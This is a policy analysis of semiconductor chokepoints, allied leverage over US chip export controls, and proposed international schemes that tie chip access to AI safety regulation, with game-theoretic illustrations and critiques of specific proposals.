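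The Netherlands appears at first to have benefited from acting later than the United States. The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022, which a senior Commerce Department official called a "down payment". The Netherlands did not publish its rule until June 2023, and Dutch licences then allowed ASML to ship a reported 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November.

The interviews suggest that the delay was not a Dutch victory, because the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked some licences in January 2024, soon after US officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping. A former US official told Dylan that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

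The United States could have used its foreign direct product rule from the start, and one official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Officials gave several reasons for waiting. The main one was that the Biden administration valued voluntary cooperation with allies. Some officials also feared that allied companies would design American parts out of their products. No former US official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

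This is fairly strong evidence that the Dutch did not deter Washington, though former American officials may not like to admit that a small ally constrained them. The Netherlands never openly threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the study cannot show how Washington would have reacted to such a threat. It also concerns one country acting alone, which is what a pledge is supposed to change.

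The monopoly drew pressure on the Dutch government because Washington could keep the most advanced machines out of China by persuading that government alone. If companies in ten countries had made the machines, Washington would have needed ten agreements.

Using the monopoly against Washington would have been much harder. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, notes that less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe. A Dutch embargo on American and Asian customers would therefore have cut off most of the company's income, and would also have encouraged those customers to look for substitutes. In *The Limits of Leverage*, the policy blogger guywj suggests that a chokepoint, like a bee's sting, works only once.

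The pressure has continued. In July 2026, according to Casteels, the US Commerce Secretary told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every machine through remote monitoring. While Congress was considering the MATCH Act, the Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against the bill but made no threat of its own.

### Escalation dominance

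A state has escalation dominance if it can hit back harder at every stage of a dispute, including by moving the dispute into defence, finance or trade. If the Netherlands delayed EUV deliveries to American chipmakers, the United States could withhold the Californian light sources that the machines need. It could then raise tariffs on Dutch goods, restrict Dutch banks or share less intelligence about Russia. The Dutch have no comparable replies, so they have good reason not to delay deliveries.

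This is the fourth case in the table. The suppliers' machines and memory are as valuable as before, but the cost of withholding them rises from 3 to 5 because of American threats. If the suppliers believe the threats, Washington may never have to carry them out.

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country real influence over a stronger power only if three conditions hold: the stronger power cannot replace what the country withholds, the stronger power loses more than the country does, and the country can survive the response for long enough. EUV machines meet the first condition, but the Dutch probably could not survive the response for long enough.

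Timing makes the third condition harder to meet. American factories and TSMC already have EUV machines, so an embargo might take a year or more to noticeably reduce the supply of chips. But the United States can cut off access to design software or an online AI model within days, so a European government could be under severe domestic pressure before its own embargo had much effect.

### Pooling the chokepoints

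If the Netherlands is too weak alone, several countries might do better by combining what they control. Judith Dada made this case in The Economist after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. According to guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, her coalition would combine:

- Dutch lithography
- South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM)
- Japanese chipmaking equipment
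- Canadian and Norwegian energy
- German industrial data
- British talent and security expertise

The coalition would use these to negotiate access to American AI models, but the same countries could enforce a chip pledge.

Some of the contributions would be far more useful as threats than others. South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, and Nvidia could not finish many AI processors without it. Withholding Dutch and Japanese machines would matter as much in the long term but would take longer to have an effect. Canada and Norway could refuse electricity to new American data centres. Britain could hardly order its researchers to stop working for American companies, and withholding German factory data would not stop anyone from making chips.

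Some of these assets could also leave the coalition through a sale. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls Google's 2014 purchase of the London AI company DeepMind a cautionary tale. Members would need to screen foreign takeovers of the companies the pact relied on.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks South Korea, Japan and Britain are unlikely to be reliable members of a coalition that America opposes, because they need American security guarantees (Leicht 2026, *The Moonshot*). Without South Korea and Japan, the coalition would lose its memory chips and much of its equipment. In the model, two remaining suppliers could impose a loss of at most 8, so the pledge would fail however highly they valued it.

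Adding countries might not help. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* suggests that the EU could have less bargaining power than a smaller group because its eastern members need American troops to deter Russia. Those members could delay or oppose a joint response. A better design would let them contribute money and share in the pact's protection without a veto over retaliation.

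guywj accepts that Washington might pick off the members one by one, but argues that pooling is worth trying because the chokepoints already exist. If the coalition held, members could avoid the $500 billion that Leicht estimates a joint AI model would cost. If it collapsed, they would have learned this cheaply.

Using a coalition and failing could harm its members much more than forming one. Washington would learn which governments gave in and what it took to make them do so, and customers might start replacing the suppliers that had threatened them. A cautious coalition could begin with joint stocks of spare parts or a common position on licences, which would test its unity without provoking a large response.

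### Access in return for data centres

Leicht's own proposals start from what other countries can offer the United States. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises middle powers (advanced or influential economies other than the United States and China) to build up industries that turn AI into physical goods. If AI makes every factory more productive, an ally with many good factories becomes more valuable. Japan or Germany could then trade its industrial capacity for computing power and access to models, without threatening to withhold anything.

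Leicht's *Import Imperatives* sets out a more specific version, called "compute for access". A government would support building data centres in its country and sign a long agreement with a major AI developer. The developer would guarantee the government certain services and agree on terms for the country's companies. Leicht says a technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to this, but it has stalled.

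Leicht separates three risks that such an agreement should cover. A developer might raise prices, which customers can resist if they can switch to a rival. It might ration computing power in a shortage, and having several suppliers and some domestic data centres would then help. Or the exporting country might cut off access entirely. Leicht recommends preparing for a cutoff with secure national sites for the most sensitive work and a less capable model from a close ally as a fallback. He thinks full protection would cost too much in normal times.

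Unlike a pledge, this arrangement gives the American company a stake in maintaining the relationship. A company with billions of dollars of equipment in Norway has a reason to lobby against a ban on serving Norwegians. But if the company also runs the data centre, the US government could order it to turn those customers away. The agreement would be safer if the host country owned some of the chips and could run models on them itself.

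### A joint model for $500 billion

Leicht thinks that if access cannot be made reliable, the only real alternative is for middle powers to build a leading AI model together. The table adds up his rough estimates for the first four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Winning public support, for example through electricity subsidies | 80 |
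| Staff | 65 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The total averages about $125 billion a year. By comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American technology companies will spend over $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. Leicht argues that the project could spend less than an American company because it would not initially have to serve a mass market.

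The project would not remove the need for a chip pledge, because it would require about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, or 750,000 a year. That is 50% more than the United Arab Emirates could import under its preliminary agreement with Washington. Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer, but the US government might not, particularly if it had just restricted American models because it considered them dangerous.

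Leicht therefore adds what he calls a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, members would restrict exports of EUV machines and raw materials, and of memory too if South Korea took part. He thinks this is more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as leverage, because the whole coalition would back the threat and it would put pressure on Nvidia as well as the US government. Nvidia would have a strong reason to argue the members' case in Washington, since it would lose a customer and its own supplies. The demand would also be modest, since members would ask the United States only to keep selling chips.

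In the model, a modest demand reduces the state's gain from a cut-off. If Washington expected the project to fail, it might gain only 3 by blocking it, and even the weak pledge would deter that because Washington would lose 4 by breaking it. But the gain from blocking would rise if the project began to succeed, so the pledge could protect the project while it was harmless to American interests and then fail once it became a serious competitor.

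Leicht also has a useful idea for keeping members together. They would irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure. This commitment is like the deposit in the model, but much larger. A chip pledge could use a smaller one.

He does not expect governments to build the joint model. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, he said that probably no treasury would pay its share of a speculative project with no clear customers and a high risk of American retaliation. He also estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

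### *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031*, a widely read scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, including Dada, describes what could happen if Europe never developed a common response. In it, Washington demands control of ASML in March 2031.

In the summary of Europe 2031, several smaller failures precede the crisis. In 2028 the United States forces the Netherlands to stop exporting older lithography machines to China. Other EU members offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. In 2029 the United States rations access to AI by country. The EU considers its strongest trade measures, but too few governments vote for them.

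By 2031 the United States fears that a weakened Europe will move closer to China. It proposes to put ASML into a Dutch-American holding company, with Washington controlling output, customers and technology transfers. Europe would receive investment, and its citizens would receive direct payments, starting at perhaps €100 per person a year. If the EU refused, it would lose all access to American AI. China then threatens to restrict rare earths and robots if the Dutch accept.

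The offer resembles the side payments in the model. Paying €100 a year to each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents would cost the United States around €45 billion a year. The three governments that first receive the offer hide it from the others, fearing that the others would want to accept. Washington makes the offer public, and Europe's leaders arrive at the final talks divided.

The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show that any of this is likely. One especially doubtful assumption is that the United States acquires enough EUV machines and maintenance skill, through Taiwanese partners, to manage without ASML for longer than Europe can manage without American AI. Stockpiling machines is plausible, but keeping them running for long without ASML's engineers and parts would be much harder.

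Critics object more to the recommendations. Juijn and colleagues want Europe to build far more computing capacity with American companies and to form a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The policy writer frederike calculates that the target for 2031 would require 55 gigawatts of AI data centres in Europe, up from about 2. These data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024.

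frederike also finds a conflict within the plan. The proposed allies would all be competing for the same scarce chips, electricity and investment, which would make it easier for Washington to reward one of them for leaving the coalition. A guarantee of access, in frederike's view, is worthless if it lasts only as long as it costs Washington nothing. That is a fair objection to a guarantee with no penalty attached, and it applies equally to a solidarity pledge without one.

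In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Caffarra (2026) makes a related point about Leicht's more recent work. She argues that European manufacturers would lose their bargaining power once they had built their factories around one American model, because they would no longer have other options. She expects long-term contracts to offer little protection after that. Her argument supports putting some money into alternatives, such as models that anyone can download and run, even if they are less capable.

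von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, thinks the scenario overlooks one of Europe's strongest sources of influence, which is access to its market. He cites an estimate that AI developers confined to the United States would need to earn $2,400 a month from each of 70 million office workers. That comes to about $2 trillion a year. The threat is credible in that Europe can carry it out without anyone else's machines or chips. But European companies would lose the same services, and developers short of computing power could sell some of it to other customers instead. Limits on public contracts would be easier to sustain than a general ban.

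### With or without the United States?

If the United States signed, the pledge would cover Nvidia's chips, but the United States would also be the member best able to break it, because the others could not match its retaliation. They would have to rely more on restraints inside the United States, including companies that need allied suppliers and officials who value the alliance. The interviews suggest that such officials were an important restraint under President Biden. According to Leicht, the Trump administration did not seriously consider the effects on allies when it cut off Anthropic's models.

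A law would restrain a president more than a pledge would. Congress could require BIS to give notice, present evidence and set a time limit before restricting exports to a whole member country. In return, the United States would receive the same protection for its supplies of EUV machines and HBM. Washington might still refuse, since it has so far obtained those supplies without giving up any powers.

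Without the United States, the members would be more evenly matched. A pact might then work in a dispute like the one over Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea, since Japan could not have threatened all the other suppliers with severe losses in defence or finance. The pact could also stop members from exploiting one another during an American cut-off, for example by taking over a victim's orders.

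The pledge would do little for a country that Washington wanted to deprive of chips. The United States could also use the foreign direct product rule to make ASML stop supplying another member, even if the Dutch government wanted to keep its promise. The pact would have to treat this as a cut-off by an outsider and help the affected member instead of punishing the Netherlands.

As a practical compromise, the allies could agree among themselves first, then jointly ask the United States for a narrower promise on notice periods and continued servicing. They would gain less than from full American membership, but the United States would be more likely to keep a promise that required little sacrifice.

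### Taiwan's exposure

Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so in principle it could impose a larger loss than any other member. But it is the member least able to do so to the United States, because it depends on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese attack. If Taiwan is one of the four suppliers in the model but cannot retaliate, the other three together impose a loss of 9 in response to a cut-off, and the pledge fails.

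Taiwan could still benefit from membership. A promise to keep supplying spare parts and engineering support would protect its factories from disputes between the United States and the Netherlands. Taiwan would also have less to fear from a member threatening to withhold them to get priority for its own chips.

The pledge would not protect buyers if China blockaded or invaded Taiwan. Taiwan would not have broken its word, but its chips would stop arriving, and the other members could not replace 90% of the supply by sharing what remained. Building more factories elsewhere would reduce that danger over many years. Taiwan might object to paying for them, because its partners' dependence on its chips is part of the reason they have an interest in defending the island.

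### Would controls on China survive?

A pledge could weaken controls on China by removing the threats that helped create them. Dylan's interviews indicate that the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines as early without American pressure. They had a lot to lose, since China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of these machines in 2024. If the pledge had protected the Netherlands from American penalties, ASML would probably have sold more of these machines to China.

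But compulsion can also weaken the controls. Officials worried that allied companies would remove American parts from their products, which would take away the legal basis for future restrictions. A company that trusted its access to American technology would have less reason to spend money replacing it. When the Dutch matched American rules in 2024, they regained control over some of ASML's exports. A pledge could give allies the same reward more reliably.

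Protection from Chinese retaliation would help too. If China restricted rare earths after the Netherlands tightened its controls, other members could share supplies or compensate Dutch companies. That would make joining the controls less risky, especially for small countries.

According to Dylan, the American rule of October 2023, which extended US control to ASML's older immersion machines, let the Dutch tell China that Washington had given them no choice. A government that accepted the same restrictions voluntarily, as a condition of a pledge, could not say this and might face more retaliation from Beijing.

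The pledge's effect would therefore depend on what members had to do to stay protected. If it protected a country whatever it sold to China, governments with valuable Chinese customers would have less reason to refuse them. If it protected only countries that enforced agreed controls, joining would be more attractive than acting alone under American pressure. Members would probably also need to exchange sales and licensing data every month, since even the Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML sold to China in 2023.

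## Should access to chips depend on how a country regulates AI?

A solidarity pledge could protect only members that regulate AI to an agreed standard. Several published schemes similarly make access to chips a reward for safe conduct. They are meant to prevent a country with lax rules from buying chips from careful partners and training a model that endangers everyone.

BIS does not currently base access to chips on how a country regulates AI. According to the Senate Banking Committee's May summary (2026), the AI OVERWATCH Act would speed up exports to allies by American companies that meet security and ownership standards, regardless of those allies' AI laws.

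The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March, would ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands in the United States. These include government approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and data centres that create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills. The ban would have no exemption for allies and would start on the day the bill became law. Japan, for example, could lose access to chips because of its labour rules even if it tested every dangerous model. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

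In September, Sanders and Casar proposed a looser commitment in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The United States would use international agreements, allied coordination and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Superintelligence here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that member countries make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, under standards limited to catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries. They would jointly deny chips, cloud computing and dangerous models to outsiders who might undercut the first two commitments.

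Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and governments would monitor the largest users of computing power to find out who was building such models. Countries receiving benefits could choose among subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe warns against benefits that a country could keep after breaking the agreement. Reserved capacity in another member's data centre is safer in this respect than a shipment of chips.

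O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Members would instead negotiate common standards and write them into national law. Inspectors from a central organisation would check compliance, and members would assess one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

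### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a stricter link between certification and imports. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards and certify countries whose regulation met them. Parties to a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not certified. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries that do not accept international safeguards face restrictions on nuclear imports.

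To pass, a country would eventually need to make developers assess risks before large training runs, protect their models from theft and accept data-centre audits. Regulators might also decide whether a company could release a risky model. A country that failed could correct its rules and apply again. Belfield expects the scheme to cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so it would hardly affect makers of phones and cars.

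The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Companies record every transfer of an advanced chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six firms, including Nvidia and TSMC.
2. Auditors check random chips and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any that are missing.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
4. Parties withhold chips from countries without certified regulation.

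The location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. Belfield says a chip in China would take a few microseconds longer to answer than one in Europe. The difference would actually be tens of milliseconds, because even light needs more than 20 milliseconds to travel between the two, so the check should be easier than Belfield suggests.

### Votes and shares in a joint project

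Forethought proposes that countries go beyond common rules and build AGI together. Its draft treaty names nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose place in the chip supply chain gives them what Forethought calls "hard power".

Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. Non-member countries that observed the same limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing", which would entitle them to a share of profits, access to some models and trade in AI products. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. Only members would have the right to buy frontier chips, so a careful country that bought no shares in the project would have no guarantee of supply.

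Votes would be allocated according to shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders a combined 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote. Most questions would be decided by simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone.

Decisions on enforcement or on a country's good standing would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any such decision, including one against itself. The four supply-chain countries could also block a decision by acting together, since only five founders would remain. If companies bought the entire 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 67.5%, just above two-thirds, and the founders' consent could be the only real check on Washington.

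### An agreement to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that relies on chip tracking more than any of the other schemes. The institute, an American research group, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

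The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. One server with eight B200s would exceed that limit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours.

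Chip sales between members would have a "presumption of approval", while sales to outsiders would have a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of an executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. China could therefore stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to Samsung. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule by the risk that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

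A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The council could respond to violations by requiring more monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, members could attack the data centres involved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

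Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a related scheme in which the United States, China and other chipmaking countries would create an agency to oversee large AI computations. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, and members would use export controls to limit what outsiders could buy.

### The conflict with a solidarity pledge

An unconditional pledge would remove the main penalty in these schemes whenever the offender had also joined the pledge. Suppose Japan belonged to both Chips for Peace and a solidarity pledge, then weakened its AI rules to attract developers. The other members could expel it from Chips for Peace and stop selling it chips, except that they would have promised under the pledge to keep selling. They could still deny chips to countries that had joined neither agreement.

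In an emergency, however, members would give up less than this suggests. A country that already had 100,000 B200s, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, could pass Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations in a little over four months. Its partners could threaten to block its later expansion, but that would probably not stop the training run.

Remote controls on chips would let a country carry out a threat to cut off access much faster. Belfield discusses chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps renewing a digital certificate. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to "kill switches" in the project's data centres, and Scher and colleagues would let their council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Such controls would make safety rules easier to enforce, but a buyer could lose the use of chips it already owned as well as future deliveries.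 A pledge would then have to guarantee certificate renewals too.

The penalty would also have to work against the United States. If Congress failed to pass the required laws, the Netherlands and South Korea would be expected to withhold EUV machines and memory from their main security partner. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that most middle powers have an interest in jointly deterring anyone from building superintelligence, and could begin without the superpowers. The evidence from ASML supports Leicht, at least when one ally makes the threat alone.

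### A safety exception by joint vote

A pledge could let members withhold chips on safety grounds only if enough of them agreed. The number of votes required would have to be low enough to deter real breaches and high enough to protect members from false accusations.

Suppose a country would gain 4 by weakening its rules and lose 10 if the others cut off its chips. The threat deters it only if the chance of a cut-off is above 40%. Five other members vote on the cut-off, and each has an 80% chance of supporting it after a real breach and a 30% chance if the accuser is using safety as a pretext. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that members vote independently.

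| Votes needed | Chance of a cut-off after a real breach | Chance of a cut-off on a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.2% |
| At least four | 74% | 3% |
| At least three | 94% | 16% |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost entirely prevents a cut-off on a pretext, but it makes the threat of a cut-off too weak to deter the breach. Requiring four votes works much better. In practice, though, a powerful accuser could pressure every voter at once, which would raise the chance of a cut-off on a pretext far above 3%. A secret ballot might help a little.

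### Protection for certified members

Alternatively, the pledge could protect a member fully for as long as it held a safety certificate. Scher and colleagues' presumption of approval for chip sales between members works somewhat like this. Buyers could plan more easily than under a joint exception, because officials would review a country's rules periodically and could not reconsider them with every order.

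The body that issued the certificates would have great power over supply, so it would need to publish its criteria and notify members of any change. A country that failed a review might have 12 months to correct its rules. During that time, its partners could limit sales for very large new clusters but not smaller orders or repairs. Twelve months is too long if a dangerous training run is already under way, so the pledge would still need an emergency vote, with a short time limit on any restriction.

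The penalty should probably apply only to finished chips. If members withheld machine parts from Taiwan because of its AI laws, TSMC would make fewer chips for customers in countries that had followed every rule. O'Keefe's proposal could accommodate such a compromise. Under it, allies would formalise their export controls with procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, which is also a main purpose of a solidarity pledge.

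### Who decides which countries qualify?

All these schemes give the most influence to countries that are already powerful. Belfield accepts that critics could call the Secure Chips Agreement unfair and arrogant, as some have called the NPT, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent new limits. Belfield replies that US controls already affect buyers worldwide, and that certification would offer China, which those controls exclude, a way to regain access. This reply is more persuasive for China than for friendly countries that can now buy chips freely.

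Forethought admits that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks a wider one may not be feasible. Scher and colleagues similarly defend their two-member council as reflecting actual power. O'Keefe would give other countries a larger role. Those likely to receive benefits would lead in deciding what the benefits should be and help shape the whole agreement from the beginning, though they would still depend on chipmaking countries for the hardware.

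### Could safety become a pretext?

A government that wanted to protect its own AI companies could declare a rival country's safety law inadequate. Japan's dispute with South Korea showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a claim when officials keep the evidence secret. O'Keefe's narrow standards would reduce this risk because they would leave models without dangerous capabilities to national law. By contrast, the Sanders bill's conditions on jobs and electricity bills would give officials many more grounds for refusing access.

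Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid members to use attacks on data centres as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, or for overthrowing a government. A council would review each attack, but it would act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft has no equivalent clause for a refusal to sell equipment, although a member could complain and would be owed an explanation within five days.

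Governments might be too lenient as well as too strict. O'Keefe worries that they would regulate their national champions too lightly, or exempt AI they developed for their own security. If the United States did so while enforcing the rules on other countries, those countries would have good reason to doubt that the purpose of the rules was safety.

### Would excluded countries build their own chips?

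Belfield replies that existing export controls already encourage smuggling and domestic production, and that independence from the present supply chain is years if not decades away. In 2024 Belfield also considered smuggling relatively small, a view that is harder to defend after the evidence from 2026. The reply is most convincing for countries starting from nothing, since the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips and did not join.

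Countries could also prepare by stockpiling chips. Belfield thinks this would do them little good, because old chips soon cannot compete with new ones. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more worried about stockpiles, because a country with enough old chips and better algorithms can train a dangerous model without the newest chips. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

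At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 41 in five. At the fast end, it would take 3 chips in two years. Belfield acknowledges that large gains in algorithms would weaken the case for these institutions. Barnett concludes instead that governments should start tracking chips and keep their production concentrated now, while a few factories still make nearly all of them.
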